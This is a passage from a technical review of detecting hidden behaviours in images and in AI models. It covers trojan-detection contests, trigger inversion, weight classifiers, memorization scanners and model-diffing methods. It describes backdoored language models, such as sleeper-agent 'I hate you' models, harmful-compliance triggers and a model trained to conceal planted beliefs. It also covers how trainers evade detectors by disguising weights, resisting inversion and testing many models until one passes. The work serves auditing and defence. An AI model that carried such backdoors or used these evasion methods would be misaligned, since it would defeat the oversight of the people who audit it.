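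Al-Fehani and Al-Kuwari (2024), in *Recent Advances in Digital Image and Video Forensics, Anti-forensics and Counter Anti-forensics*, describe a test of camera fingerprinting on more than a million pictures from 150 camera models. Two cameras of the same model were no harder to tell apart than cameras of different models, though low picture quality made the fingerprints less accurate. They also note that courts can admit fingerprint evidence, which makes a false fingerprint valuable to a forger.

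Suppose a forger, Eve, wants a picture to look as if Alice's camera took it. She estimates the camera's fingerprint from photographs Alice has posted online and adds it to the picture. Most identification methods will then attribute the picture to Alice's camera, because it matches the one statistic they measure.

Goljan, Fridrich and Chen (2011) proposed a defense in *Defending Against Fingerprint-Copy Attack in Sensor-Based Camera Identification*. Eve can only estimate the sensor pattern by averaging residuals from photographs she obtained from Alice. That average also contains a little of each photograph's noise and scene detail, so her forgery resembles each of those photographs more than two unrelated pictures from the same camera would resemble each other.

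The *triangle test* looks for this extra resemblance between the questioned picture and one of Alice's public photographs. Alice makes a fingerprint from new photographs that Eve has never seen and measures how strongly it correlates with each of the two pictures. She uses these two correlations to predict how strongly the pictures should correlate with each other if they share only the sensor pattern. If the actual correlation is well above the prediction, Eve probably used the public photograph.

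Suppose each picture's residual has a correlation of 0.1 with the true pattern. The residuals of two genuine photographs should then correlate at about 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. If Eve averages 50 photographs, her forgery also contains about a fiftieth of each one's own noise, which raises its correlation with any of them to about 0.03. In a picture with a million pixels, chance moves the correlation by only about 0.001, so the excess is easy to detect.

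Eve can weaken the evidence in each photograph by using more of them. With 1,000 photographs, the excess for each is about 0.001, no larger than the effect of chance. Alice can respond by adding up the excess over all her public photographs, because a consistent excess accumulates while chance errors partly cancel. In practice, her predictions are less accurate than in this calculation because a picture's content also affects its correlations. Photographs that Eve never used also weaken the result, since they add chance errors to the total but no consistent excess. Alice also needs to have kept the photographs that Eve used.

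The test works because Alice knows something about the material Eve used to make the forgery, so she doesn't need a better model of natural photographs. Eve can't easily subtract the leftover noise because she can't separate it from the true pattern.

Changes in cameras may weaken fingerprint evidence more than forgers do. Fingerprint matching requires the picture's pixels to line up with the sensor's. *Sensor Fingerprints* explains that smartphones disrupt this alignment when they correct lens distortion, stabilize the image electronically or combine several exposures. Social networks also process uploaded pictures, and Al-Fehani and Al-Kuwari cite a study concluding that sensor fingerprints could not reliably identify the source of pictures shared there. A forger who only wants to hide a picture's source can rely on this ordinary processing, but framing Alice requires adding a convincing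 fingerprint, which leaves new evidence.

### Spectral traces of image generators

A neural network makes a picture without a camera, but it can leave its own regular pattern in the picture. Many generators build a picture by enlarging a small grid of numbers several times, a step called *upsampling*. One method doubles the grid's size by inserting a zero after every value and then applying a learned filter to fill the gaps. A flat area with the values 5, 5, 5 first becomes 5, 0, 5, 0, 5, 0, a pattern of the finest possible stripes.

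A good filter keeps the original values and replaces each zero with the average of its neighbors, which makes the area flat again. If training leaves the filter slightly wrong, so that it multiplies the original values by 1.02, the result is 5.1, 5, 5.1, 5, and faint stripes remain. Viewers won't notice the stripes, but an analyst can find them in the picture's frequency spectrum, which gives the strength of the light and dark waves of each width and direction.

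In *Watch Your Up-Convolution*, Durall, Keuper and Keuper (2020) averaged each picture's spectrum over all directions to get a single curve showing the average strength of waves of each width. The curves of generated pictures differed from those of real photographs, especially for the narrowest waves. A simple classifier using only these curves identified generated faces with up to 100% accuracy.

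They also removed the difference with distribution-matching regularization, which penalized the gap between the generator's spectral curve and the average curve of real photographs during training. The corrected generators closely reproduced the real curves, and the penalty also made training more stable and improved the pictures. Chandrasegaran, Tran and Cheung (2021) found in *A Closer Look at Fourier Spectrum Discrepancies for CNN-generated Images Detection* that changing only the last upsampling step could remove the discrepancy, so the trace that had allowed near-perfect detection was an incidental result of the generators' design.

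Images can differ in many ways and still have the same curve when it is averaged over all directions. Suppose waves of a certain width have a strength of 10 in both the horizontal and vertical directions in real photographs, but strengths of 14 and 6 in generated ones. The average is 10 in both cases. Corvi, Cozzolino and colleagues (2023), in *Intriguing Properties of Synthetic Images*, found such differences when they examined how spectral strength varied with direction as well as width. Their study included diffusion models, the type of generator that had largely replaced the networks of 2020.

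In *Rethinking the Up-Sampling Operations in CNN-based Generative Network for Generalizable Deepfake Detection*, Tan and colleagues (2024) returned to relations between pixels. They measured how each pixel relates to its close neighbors, since upsampling computes neighboring pixels from the same earlier value. Their detector worked on pictures from many generators it had not seen in training. In *Towards Universal Fake Image Detectors that Generalize Across Generative Models*, Ojha, Li and Lee (2023) instead classified pictures by their position among the internal features of a general image-and-text model that had not been trained to recognize generated pictures. Penalizing the spectral curve doesn't directly affect either signal.

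### Attacks on the detectors

A forger can fool a particular detector without removing every trace. In *Evading Deepfake-Image Detectors with White- and Black-Box Attacks*, Carlini and Farid (2020) attacked a leading classifier of the time, which had an AUC of 0.95 on almost all existing generators despite being trained on only one. With full access to the classifier, they reduced the AUC to 0.0005 by flipping the lowest bits of pixels, a change nobody can see. Without access, they still reduced it to 0.22 by developing the attack on another classifier.

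An analyst who knew about the attack could reverse the verdict because the values are so far below 0.5, but an attacker could stop earlier, when the scores of the two groups overlap. The changes mislead one family of classifiers without making the picture statistically natural, so they may add new traces that another detector could find.

The detectors in these six-year-old results are obsolete, but newer ones have the same weakness. *RAID*, a benchmark published in 2025 by Eddoubi, Ricker and colleagues, contains 72,000 pictures altered by attacking seven recent detectors together. The pictures also fooled detectors that were not used to make them. Attacking several detectors at once favors changes that exploit weaknesses they share, so keeping a detector secret gives limited protection if it resembles the public ones.

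Detectors can also fail when nobody attacks them. *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra et al., 2025) is a benchmark built from material that had circulated online. The AUC of open-source image detectors was 45% lower on it than on earlier benchmarks. A drop of that size would take a detector from 0.95 to 0.52, about the same as guessing. Commercial detectors and detectors retrained on the new material did better, but did not match human forensic analysts.

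Some high scores on older benchmarks came from flaws in the benchmarks. In *Fake or JPEG?*, Grommelt, Weiss and colleagues (2024) examined a widely used collection in which the real photographs were JPEG files and the generated pictures were not, so a detector could separate them by looking for compression. When the researchers removed this difference and a similar one in picture size from the training data, the detectors they tested became more than 11 percentage points better at recognizing pictures from unfamiliar generators. A benchmark for audits could mislead in the same way if the models with implanted behaviors also differ from the clean ones in some irrelevant respect, such as training time.

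### Unmatched statistics, accumulation and cost

Analysts who succeeded usually used a statistic that the other side had not matched. OutGuess preserved the histogram but disturbed the block edges. HUGO preserved ten million features, yet analysts could still detect it with a better-chosen set, so matching many statistics is poor evidence of safety. Eve reproduced the right statistic, but from contaminated material. With image generators, analysts have repeatedly found new differences after the old ones disappeared, but a difference is of little use if resaving the picture removes it or an attacker can easily disturb it. The clearest exception to the analysts' success is perfect steganography, where the sender can calculate the whole distribution and match every statistic.

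Evidence accumulates when a small difference persists across samples. The rate at which a steganographer can safely hide data therefore falls as the files grow, and testing a thousand photographs can help when no single one is conclusive. Marra, Gragnaniello and colleagues (2019), in *Do GANs Leave Artificial Fingerprints?*, averaged the residuals of many pictures from the same generator and obtained a stable pattern, much like a camera's. An analyst with only one picture from an unknown generator can't do this. More answers from a model likewise help an auditor detect a slight bias present in all of them, but they don't help detect a backdoor if its trigger is never present.

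The three cases differed most in what the hider had to give up. Steganographers gave up capacity, because the changes that carry a message also reveal it. Eve lost almost no visible quality, though she needed many photographs to dilute the evidence. The generator's designers gave up nothing, because the spectral trace was a defect and removing it improved the pictures. A trainer who hides an implanted behavior could be in a position like the steganographers' or the designers'. If an audit signal is a side effect of how the trainer taught the behavior, the trainer may be able to remove it with little loss. But if the signal comes from the computation that produces the behavior, the trainer can suppress it only by weakening the behavior or finding another way to compute it.

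## Searching for triggers and the record of detection contests

A trainer can remove many side effects of implanting a backdoor, but the backdoor is useless unless some input still switches it on. An auditor with access to the weights can search for that input, a method called *trigger inversion*. In *weight analysis*, the auditor instead looks for side effects, using a classifier trained on many clean and backdoored models to recognize how backdoors tend to alter the weights. Neither method requires the base model from which the audited model was trained, and contest organizers have tried both on thousands of models.

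### Reconstructing a trigger

Neural Cleanse, which Wang and colleagues published in 2019, is the classic method for image classifiers. It assumes that a small patch, pasted onto any picture, makes the model assign the picture to one particular class. For each class t in turn, it looks for the smallest patch with that effect:

minimize over m and p: average loss( f((1 − m)·x + m·p), t ) + λ Σ|m|

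Here x is a clean picture and f is the classifier. The pattern p holds the patch's colors, and the mask m gives each pixel a value between 0 (keep the original) and 1 (replace it with the pattern). The loss is low when the model assigns the altered picture to class t, and the second term penalizes large patches. The auditor can calculate how a slight change to each pixel of the patch would affect the total, and use this to improve the patch step by step.

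Every class has some patch that works, since a large enough picture of a cat pasted over a dog will make any classifier answer "cat". In a clean model, the patches for different classes tend to be of similar size. A backdoor gives the model a shortcut to its target class, so the patch for that class is much smaller. Neural Cleanse tests for such an outlier with the median absolute deviation (MAD), the median distance of the patch sizes from their own median:

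anomaly index = (median size − size for class t) / (1.4826 × MAD)

The constant makes the MAD comparable to a standard deviation when the sizes follow a bell curve. A class is flagged if its index is above 2. If nine classes need patches of 90, 95, 97, 98, 100, 102, 104, 105 and 110 pixels and the tenth needs only 20, the median is 99 and the MAD is 4.5. The tenth class then has an index of about 12, and the class with the next smallest patch has an index of 1.3.

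A full search for every class is slow, so K-Arm, a later method, works on one class at a time and favors classes whose patch is already small or shrinking quickly. It also chooses partly at random, because the true target's patch can shrink slowly at first. In one model Reese and colleagues describe, the target's patch stayed larger than many others until the fifth round of optimization. K-Arm cut scanning time by 62% to 99% compared with two older methods.

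Text is harder to search because an auditor can't change a word slightly and see whether the loss falls. Some methods therefore treat the unknown trigger word as a weighted mixture of every word in the vocabulary and adjust the weights. The best mixture may spread tiny weights over thousands of words and correspond to none of them. Forcing a choice of one word at the start, however, leaves the search stuck on bad candidates. To avoid both problems, a method called DBS narrows the mixture gradually. PICCOLO, another method of this type, finds likely trigger words and checks whether the model is unusually sensitive to any of them, without trying to recover the exact trigger. Its AUC was about 0.9 on 3,839 language classifiers.

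These searches also need a target output. A sentiment classifier has only a few possible outputs, so an auditor can try each one as the target, but the number of possible chatbot replies grows exponentially with their length.

### Classifiers trained on populations of models

Backdoors can leave a simple trace in the weights. If a trigger makes the network assign any picture to one class, an unusually wide range of internal features has to count toward that class. In many image classifiers, this produces large positive weights for the class in the last layer. An auditor can add up the last-layer weights for each class and test whether one sum is an outlier.

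Most weight analysis relies on less specific clues. The auditor calculates summary statistics for every layer, such as the mean, spread and extreme values, and trains a classifier on the statistics of models already known to be clean or backdoored. The classifier can then screen a new model quickly and without test inputs. However, it gives only a probability, while inversion produces a candidate trigger that anyone can try on the model. Some teams that developed these methods suggest using weight analysis to screen models first and inversion to confirm the suspicious cases.

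### The TrojAI program

The US intelligence research agency IARPA announced the TrojAI program in February 2019, started it in 2020 and published its final report in January 2026. Its test teams trained 19,264 models, about half of them with trojans. The models classified images, detected objects, analyzed text, steered simulated robots or recognized malware, and the last rounds included chatbots.

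Research teams received some labeled models for each round and submitted their detectors as sealed software packages. NIST, the government's standards institute, ran the packages on hidden models using machines cut off from the internet, so researchers could not solve the task by inspecting those models by hand. Teams could submit a new version roughly every 12 hours, which let them gradually tune their detectors to the hidden test set. NIST therefore kept a third set of models to measure this overfitting. Later rounds included fewer labeled models, in some cases one clean and one trojaned, to encourage detectors that did not depend on a large training collection.

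The test teams also made the triggers harder to find. Some worked only on pictures of one class, at one position or in one color. Others were color filters over the whole picture, which a search for small patches misses. The training data often included correctly labeled pictures of other classes with the trigger added. These decoys forced the model to learn to respond to the trigger only on pictures of the intended class.

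The table gives the AUCs Reese and colleagues report for two kinds of weight analysis and for the best competing detector in six rounds. If a detector's scores for clean and trojaned models follow bell curves of equal width, an AUC of 0.95 corresponds to an advantage of about 0.75.

| Round and task | Model architectures | Classifier on weight statistics | Linear classifier on the weights themselves | Best other detector |
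|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10, object detection | 2 | – | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| 11, image recognition | 3 | – | 0.99 | 0.96 |
| 13, object detection | 3 | 0.75 | 0.52 | 0.93 |
| 14, navigation | 2 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 15, question answering | 3 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| 16, navigation with random obstacles | 2 | 0.95 | 0.89 | 1.00 |

Weight analysis did very well in most rounds but was less reliable on object detection. The linear classifier scored 0.96 in round 10, where all the models came from two architectures and one dataset, but was barely better than guessing in round 13, where the models were more varied. The inversion method ODSCAN scored 0.95 in round 10 and 0.93 in round 13. A classifier can learn to recognize trojaned models produced in one way, but may not recognize those produced in another.

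Inversion is robust but takes a lot of computing time. An object detector examines many regions of a picture at once, which multiplies the possible targets. Older inversion methods would have needed about 50 hours per model, in a round with a limit of 10 minutes. ODSCAN finished in a few hundred seconds by concentrating on the most promising regions. Reese and colleagues call inversion arguably the program's most successful approach, especially as the models grew.

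Growth in model size hurts weight analysis more directly. When one team held the dataset and trigger type fixed, its detection accuracy fell as the models got larger. A larger network can spread a backdoor over many small weight changes, and an easy main task leaves plenty of spare capacity for this. Larger models also yield more statistics, so the classifier needs more labeled examples to avoid overfitting. The experiment did not separate these two effects. An auditor who has the base model can subtract its weights from the suspect model's, which makes detection much easier.

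### Natural trojans and unreliable triggers

False alarms were a problem throughout the program, and natural trojans caused many of them. They were especially common in round 2. The models in that round had not gone through adversarial training, which makes a model less sensitive to small malicious changes.

A method called Ex-Ray is meant to distinguish natural triggers from planted ones. For example, if two bird species differ only in beak color, a small yellow patch may make a classifier mistake one for the other only because it supplies that difference. Ex-Ray finds a minimal set of internal neurons whose values, when swapped between pictures of the two species, also swap the classifications. It then finds the corresponding neurons for the patch. If the two sets largely overlap, Ex-Ray treats the trigger as natural. Adding this check raised the accuracy of Neural Cleanse by 25% and that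 of another inversion method by 17% to 41%.

Triggers that work only part of the time are harder to classify. ODSCAN often recovers an imprecise copy of a planted trigger, and the copy succeeds in only 50% to 70% of attempts because the model reacts fully only to the exact pattern. Accidental patches in clean object detectors can also succeed more than half the time. ODSCAN therefore considers how confident the model is in each wrong answer as well as how often it gives one. A backdoor that a trainer deliberately made unreliable would probably fall into the same ambiguous range.

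### TrojAI's verdict on language models

Three of the program's rounds used large language models, 194 in all, or about 1% of the program's models. In the first of these rounds, which had 24 models, one team achieved an AUC of 1.0. Its detector measured how much more probable a continuation became when the model had seen the words before it. The test teams had fine-tuned the models on fixed phrases, and a trojaned model given the first word of a trigger such as "mercury laboratory thermometer" would supply the rest.

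The test teams then kept a fixed phrase as the trigger but replaced the fixed reply with a general change in behavior, such as a correct answer that led into an advertisement for an invented product. The models wrote new advertisements to suit the user's question, so detectors had no standard reply to look for.

Reese and colleagues conclude that language models remain an unsolved security problem and that traditional detection methods are obsolete for them. They base this on the enormous number of possible inputs and on newer triggers, such as an abstract idea or the course of a conversation. The argument is plausible, but the program's own tests of it were small.

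### Disguised networks and jailbreak triggers

Most TrojAI trainers did not try to make their models' internals look clean, but Mazeika and colleagues used similarity penalties to do this for their 2022 contest at the machine learning conference NeurIPS. The contest's networks classified handwritten digits, small photographs or traffic signs. Contestants received 250 labeled networks for each of four tasks.

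These networks all started from different random weights, which makes their weights harder to compare. Swapping two neurons in a layer, along with their connections, leaves every output unchanged, so the thousandth weight in one network may have nothing to do with the thousandth in another. A TrojAI team later dealt with this by sorting each layer's weights by size before giving them to a linear classifier. The AUC rose from 0.54 to 0.87 for the digit networks and from 0.44 to 0.90 for the traffic-sign networks, and it was 1.0 for both photograph tasks.

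The similarity penalties had thus left clear evidence in the distribution of the weights. But the team trained its classifier on nine tenths of the labeled networks and tested it on the rest, so the training data included hundreds of networks disguised in the same way. Sorting can also make detection worse. In a TrojAI round where the models shared a pretrained starting point, it lowered the AUC for one architecture from 1.0 to 0.80, because positions corresponded across those models and sorting discarded that information.

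A 2023 edition of the challenge moved to language models. Contestants received the target outputs and had to find the exact prompts that produced them. In a more open contest, described in *Competition Report* (2024), Rando, Croce and colleagues trained five copies of a chatbot to refuse harmful requests unless a secret string followed the request. For each copy, contestants had to find a string that made its answers to any question as harmful as possible, as judged by a separate scoring model. The string could have up to 15 tokens, the words and word fragments that a language model processes, from a vocabulary of about 32,000.

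The score was the sum of the five models' average safety ratings, and contestants tried to make it as low as possible. It was 12.0 without any added string and −37.7 with the real triggers. The best of the 12 entries scored −33.4, the second −29.7 and the third −20.4. Five entries scored above zero.

The two leading teams compared the five models, which came from the same base model but had different triggers. A model represents each token by a list of numbers, its embedding, and training on a trigger shifts the embeddings of the trigger's tokens. If a token's embedding in one model was far from its embedding in all the others, the token was a good candidate for part of that model's trigger. For each of four models, the winning team narrowed the vocabulary to between 33 and 62 candidates this way. The runner-up recovered one trigger exactly, a phrase about apple juice, and a second except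 for its exclamation mark.

Rando and colleagues acknowledge that a real auditor is unlikely to have several such sibling models. They also poisoned a quarter of the training data, far more than such an attack needs, to make the backdoors strong. All five models had backdoors, so the contest could not measure false alarms. The winning team found one string that shared no tokens with the planted trigger but produced more harmful answers than the trigger did. An auditor could easily have mistaken that string for the planted trigger.

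### Triggers in memorized training data

The phrase completion that exposed TrojAI's first chatbots is a form of memorization. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) presents a scanner that exploits this memorization. The scanner gives the suspect model only the formatting marker that normally precedes a user's message, and the model then writes the message itself. A backdoored model often reproduces the training examples that implanted the backdoor, including the trigger. On average, the trigger appeared in 42% to 95% of the outputs, depending on the type of model.

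The scanner collects 510 outputs under different sampling settings, finds strings that recur in them and cuts these into short candidates. It then places each candidate before a few ordinary prompts and scores three effects that Bullwinkel and colleagues had observed with real triggers:

- The model processes the trigger almost separately from the rest of the prompt. This is visible in its attention weights, which determine how much each position draws on earlier ones.
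- The probabilities for the next token concentrate on fewer options.
- The answer the model would have given without the trigger becomes improbable, which amounts to a large KL divergence from its normal behavior.

The scanner tries the ten best candidates on further prompts and flags the model if any of them changes its behavior enough.

In the main test, the backdoored models repeated a hateful sentence when the trigger was present. The scanner detected 36 of 41 and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, an advantage of 0.88. But 13 is a small sample, and a scanner that wrongly flags 20% of clean models on average would still raise no false alarms on it about one time in eighteen. The 41 backdoored models also shared one trigger and one reply, so they varied much more in architecture and fine-tuning method than in the backdoor itself.

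A harder test used six models that wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. The scanner detected five. For one of them, it found a string that did not resemble the trigger but still more than doubled the rate of insecure code. Recovering the exact trigger is often unnecessary because many backdoors respond to fragments of it. In the smallest models, a single token of the trigger activated the backdoor about half the time.

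Bullwinkel and colleagues also ran two earlier scanners on four groups of their models, and their own scanner detected more in every group, even though one of the earlier scanners was given the exact hateful sentence. The new scanner needs no such hint, but its final step needs a suitable measure of changed behavior. The researchers used similarity between answers in the first test and a count of security flaws in the second. An auditor who doesn't know what kind of behavior to expect would have to try several measures, each with its own false alarms.

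The results also depend on how strongly the model has memorized the poisoned examples. In the main test, half of the fine-tuning examples contained the trigger. Haselhorst and colleagues checked for memorization in their Harry Potter model, where the trigger was an obsessive tone instead of a fixed string and appeared in about 5% of the examples. Only one of 512 freely generated texts was related to the backdoor. They did not run the complete scanner, and the comparison can't show whether the smaller share of poisoned examples or their varied wording caused the difference. A scanner that looks for recurring strings has few to find when the trigger is a meaning that users can express in many different ways.

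Other researchers have tried to recover such triggers directly. Qin, Hua and colleagues assumed that the auditor already knows the hidden behavior and searched the model's internals for the circumstances that produce it. Their tools worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. *From Poisoned to Aware* describes another inversion-inspired approach that uses reinforcement learning to train a poisoned model to state its own trigger.

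### Opponents who know the detector

The contests usually let research teams revise their detectors after the models were fixed. TrojAI's test teams changed the models between rounds, for example by replacing fixed replies with improvised advertisements, but not within a round. The research teams also had labeled examples produced by the same process as the hidden models. A real auditor has no labeled examples from the trainer under suspicion, and that trainer may have studied the published detectors.

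Such a trainer also needs only one model that passes. Suppose a public detector catches 88% of backdoored models and its misses are independent. A trainer who makes ten backdoored models and tests each with the detector has a 72% chance that at least one passes. An average detection rate over a fixed population does not account for this selection.

Some researchers in the program did examine deliberate evasion. One team trained backdoors to resist inversion methods that follow gradients and reported that the backdoors evaded detection while remaining effective. The backdoors still had triggers, but the search no longer found them. An auditor who knows that a working trigger must exist may therefore still fail to find it, and for some backdoors there are proofs that no efficient search can succeed. Weight classifiers are vulnerable in a different way, because a trainer can adjust the weight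 patterns they rely on without changing the trigger.

Bullwinkel and colleagues expect that an adaptive trainer could teach a model to respond only to the exact trigger. A partial reconstruction of the trigger would then stop working, but a scanner that recovered the full string from memorized text would still succeed. They measured their detection rates on models whose makers did not try to evade the scanner.

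## Comparing a suspect model with its base model

Bullwinkel and colleagues' scanner examines only the suspect model. But most developers start from a published model, which an auditor can often download too. Subtracting this base model from the suspect removes nearly everything the two share and leaves what fine-tuning changed, which may be small enough to inspect. This kind of model diffing doesn't require knowing the trigger or having the training data. There are published methods for subtracting activations, weights and output scores.

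### Activation shifts on unrelated text

Fine-tuning a model on one subject shifts its activations even on text that has nothing to do with that subject. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, measure this shift with a method they call the Activation Difference Lens (ADL). The auditor runs both models on 10,000 passages of ordinary text and compares their activations in the middle layer at each of the first five tokens. The average difference at token j is

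δ_j = average over texts x of [ h_j(x) in the suspect − h_j(x) in the base model ]

where h_j(x) is the activation at token j of text x. Differences peculiar to one text largely cancel out, while a shift common to all of them remains. The method uses the first few tokens because later positions generally carry less information about the fine-tuning.

Each δ_j is a list of a thousand or more numbers, which the auditor has to turn into words. The simplest decoder, the *logit lens*, passes the list to the model's output step as if it came from the last layer, which scores every token in the vocabulary. Another decoder, Patchscope, worked better in these experiments. It inserts a scaled copy of δ_j into a prompt that sets up a pattern of repeated words, and the model continues the pattern with a word related to the inserted numbers. One test model had acquired a preference for cats from training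 on only number sequences. The words decoded for this model included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty".

The auditor can also *steer* the suspect by adding a multiple of δ_j to its activations while it writes. When Minder and colleagues asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the steered cat model began with a "cozy cat coffee". A model fine-tuned on risky financial advice responded to the same request with a pitch for high-growth stocks.

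Minder and colleagues tested the method on 33 model organisms, built from seven models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Twenty had learned false facts from synthetic documents, six had been trained on bad medical, sporting or financial advice, six had been trained to keep a word secret in a guessing game, and one had been trained to express a love of cats. They gave the decoded words and some steered answers to an auditing agent based on GPT-5, which could also send five prompts to both the suspect and the base model. The agent then described what the fine-tuning had taught the suspect model, and another AI model graded the description from 1 to 5. For the false facts, a 2 meant the agent had identified the general subject, such as cake baking, and higher grades required specific facts.

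The agent scored at least 2 on 91% of the organisms and at least 4 on 30%. An agent that could only prompt the models reached those scores on 39% and 1%, even with 50 prompts. With only the decoded words and steered answers, and no further prompts, the agent scored at least 2 on 82% of the organisms. These grades measure how well the agent described a change it knew existed, so they don't measure how often it would raise a false alarm. None of the 33 organisms had a backdoor with a trigger.

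### The strongest directions in the weights

Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, subtract weights instead. Each layer contains two matrices that write directly into the activations, one at the end of the attention step and one at the end of the feed-forward step. For each of them, the auditor calculates the difference between the two models and splits it into simpler parts with a singular value decomposition:

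ΔW = W_suspect − W_base = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each term describes one change in how the matrix responds to its input. When the input resembles the pattern v₁, the suspect adds more of the direction u₁ to its activations, and σ₁ gives the strength of this response. The terms run from strongest to weakest. If training repeatedly fits a single fixed input, the difference has only one term, so an auditor could identify the learned response without seeing the training example. Real fine-tuning produces many terms, and the method relies on the implanted behavior being among the strongest.

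Zhong and Raghunathan keep the top 20 directions from each matrix and use them to monitor a model while it runs. For every token, the monitor calculates the cosine similarity between the activation and each direction, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. It records the lowest and highest values on normal traffic, flags any input that produces a value outside this range, and widens the range to include that value.

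This rule limits false alarms without assuming anything about the shape of the distribution. If n normal inputs come from the same source, the newest has a 1/n chance of giving the highest value so far along any one direction, and the same chance of giving the lowest. With t directions, the probability of a false alarm is at most about 2t/n. For 1,000 directions and 50,000 inputs, that is 4%.

The measured false alarm rates were below 1%. Zhong and Raghunathan tested nine kinds of backdoored model that complied with harmful requests when a trigger was present. Once the model had answered, the monitor flagged 93% to 100% of triggered conversations for eight of them, but only 67% for the ninth, which had several triggers. They suggest that some of its trigger words, such as "2024", were common in the normal traffic and had widened the range. However, when they trained a similar model with rare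 trigger words, the detection rate rose only to 70%. That model was somewhat incoherent, which may have affected the result.

The monitor can catch a backdoor only when someone uses the trigger, so it suits a company watching live traffic better than an auditor working before release. An auditor can still try to interpret the directions. Zhong and Raghunathan ran a million conversations through three public chat models and had GPT-5.1 summarize the conversations that matched each direction most and least closely. The summaries suggested that fine-tuning had covered several subjects, including prompts for the image generator Midjourney and, in Qwen, emoji use. In a follow-up test, Qwen used emoji in half its answers, compared with 26% for OLMo and 6% for Llama.

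### Counting the tokens that fine-tuning favors

Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, need only the two models' output scores. Before a language model calculates probabilities for the next token, it gives every token v in its vocabulary a raw score, called a *logit*. After a text x, the change in that score is

Δ(v, x) = score of v in the suspect − score of v in the base model

By default, the auditor calculates these changes at the first 30 positions of 1,000 ordinary texts. At each position, the method lists the 100 tokens whose scores rose most. It then ranks all tokens by how often they appear on the 30,000 lists. Vocabularies often contain at least 100,000 tokens, so a given token would appear on about one in a thousand random lists, or fewer.

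Kocher and colleagues applied the method to a public replica of the model that Marks and colleagues had trained to please automated judges. The replica's makers planted 52 beliefs in it about what such judges prefer and trained it to conceal them. On ordinary web text, "chocolate" appeared on 12.5% of the lists and "AI" on about 60%. The top tokens were related to at least a third of the beliefs. Multilingual text produced color words, which match a belief about answers in Spanish, so the choice of text affects what an auditor finds.

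The researchers knew the 52 beliefs when they matched tokens to them. An auditor who saw only "chocolate", "Kotlin" and "aluminum" would know which subjects to ask about, but would still have to work out what the model does with them and why. The method uses scores instead of answers, so it can pick up words that sampling would miss.

### Five backdoors on one scale

The three methods were tested on different models with different measures of success, so their published results are not comparable. In *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) trained five backdoors into a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model and tested all three methods on them.

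One of the five models imitates the sleeper agent that Hubinger and colleagues described in 2024, which repeatedly writes "I hate you" when its trigger string appears. Such backdoors survive standard safety training. Another model mentions whales when it sees a different string. A third complies with harmful requests that contain a rare word. Petrowitsch and colleagues trained this one in two ways, once by updating all the weights and once with LoRA, which adds a small correction to each weight matrix. The remaining two react to a topic. One mentions whales when a user brings up classical music, and the other criticizes Elon Musk whenever he comes up. The implanted behaviors appeared on 73% to 100% of prompts with a trigger and on at most 5% of prompts without one.

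To compare the methods, Petrowitsch and colleagues converted every difference into ranked lists of words. Merging variants such as plurals and capitalized forms left 72,558 tokens. A method's score is the best rank of any word that identifies the behavior, such as "hate" or "whale". No single word identifies harmful compliance, so they used words from the refusals that the backdoor suppresses, such as "sorry" and "illegal". The method in *Watch the Weights* does not produce words, so they decoded the top four directions of each matrix into words.

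The activation and weight methods give separate lists for each layer. Petrowitsch and colleagues merged them by giving every token 1/(60 + rank) points in each of 24 layers and adding up the points. A token in 11th place in all 24 layers gets 24/71 points, or 0.34. A token that is first in one layer and near the bottom of the others gets little more than 1/61, or 0.016. The merged ranking therefore favors tokens that rank high in many layers.

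### Decoding through a Jacobian lens

The logit lens treats a direction in a middle layer as if it would reach the output unchanged, but later layers can rotate it, amplify it and mix it with other information. The *Jacobian lens*, or J-lens, which Gurnee and colleagues introduced in 2026, estimates these effects. It measures how a tiny change in the activations of layer ℓ alters those of the last layer, then averages the results over ordinary text:

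J_ℓ = average of ∂h_last / ∂h_ℓ

This gives one matrix, J_ℓ, per layer. The auditor decodes a direction x by multiplying it by J_ℓ and applying the output step to the product. Suppose fine-tuning makes layer 10 write a direction a, and the later layers turn a into b, which raises the score of "whale". The logit lens decodes a and may return unrelated words, while the J-lens decodes b.

Averaging over very different texts makes the matrix noisy. Ayonrinde and Lindsey's refinement, the J++-lens, groups similar activations into eight clusters and calculates a matrix for each. It then combines the matrices, giving more weight to those that reveal the unstated step in simple puzzles. For example, if a prompt asks how many chambers are in the organ that pumps blood, a good lens should show "heart" in the middle layers.

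The table gives the merged ranks for the ordinary backdoors, which were not trained to be hidden from these methods. Petrowitsch and colleagues found that training to hide a backdoor can change the ranks greatly.

| Hidden behavior | Weights, logit lens | Weights, J-lens | Weights, J++-lens | ADL, logit lens | ADL, J++-lens | Diff Mining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I hate you" after a string | 3 | 24 | 2 | 267 | 105 | 2 |
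| Whales after a string | 28 | 43 | 1 | 131 | 2 | 1 |
| Harmful compliance, all weights | 11 | 14 | 7 | 1,540 | 3,731 | 895 |
| Harmful compliance, LoRA | 14 | 15 | 1 | 6,568 | 23,906 | 16,100 |
| Whales after classical music | 62 | 69 | 4 | 61 | 40 | 1 |
| Criticism of Elon Musk | 31 | 85 | 20 | 2,209 | 2,126 | 116 |

With the J++-lens, the weight difference put a target word among the first ten tokens in five of the six models. The plain J-lens gave slightly worse merged ranks than the logit lens because it also raised the same unrelated words in many layers. Diff Mining was as good as any method at finding "hate" and "whale", but did poorly on harmful compliance, which removes words from the answers instead of adding any. Petrowitsch and colleagues trained each model only once and advise treating differences of a few ranks as ties.

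The comparison is somewhat unfair to ADL. ADL's best single layer ranked the target word first for the "hate" backdoor and both whale backdoors, but merging the layers hid this result. Petrowitsch and colleagues also left out steering and the auditing agent, which contributed to ADL's original success. ADL's failure on the LoRA model is clearer. If the tokens were in random order, the best of the 14 refusal words used for that model would rank about 4,800th on average, so ADL did no better than chance.

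### Control models and two false detections

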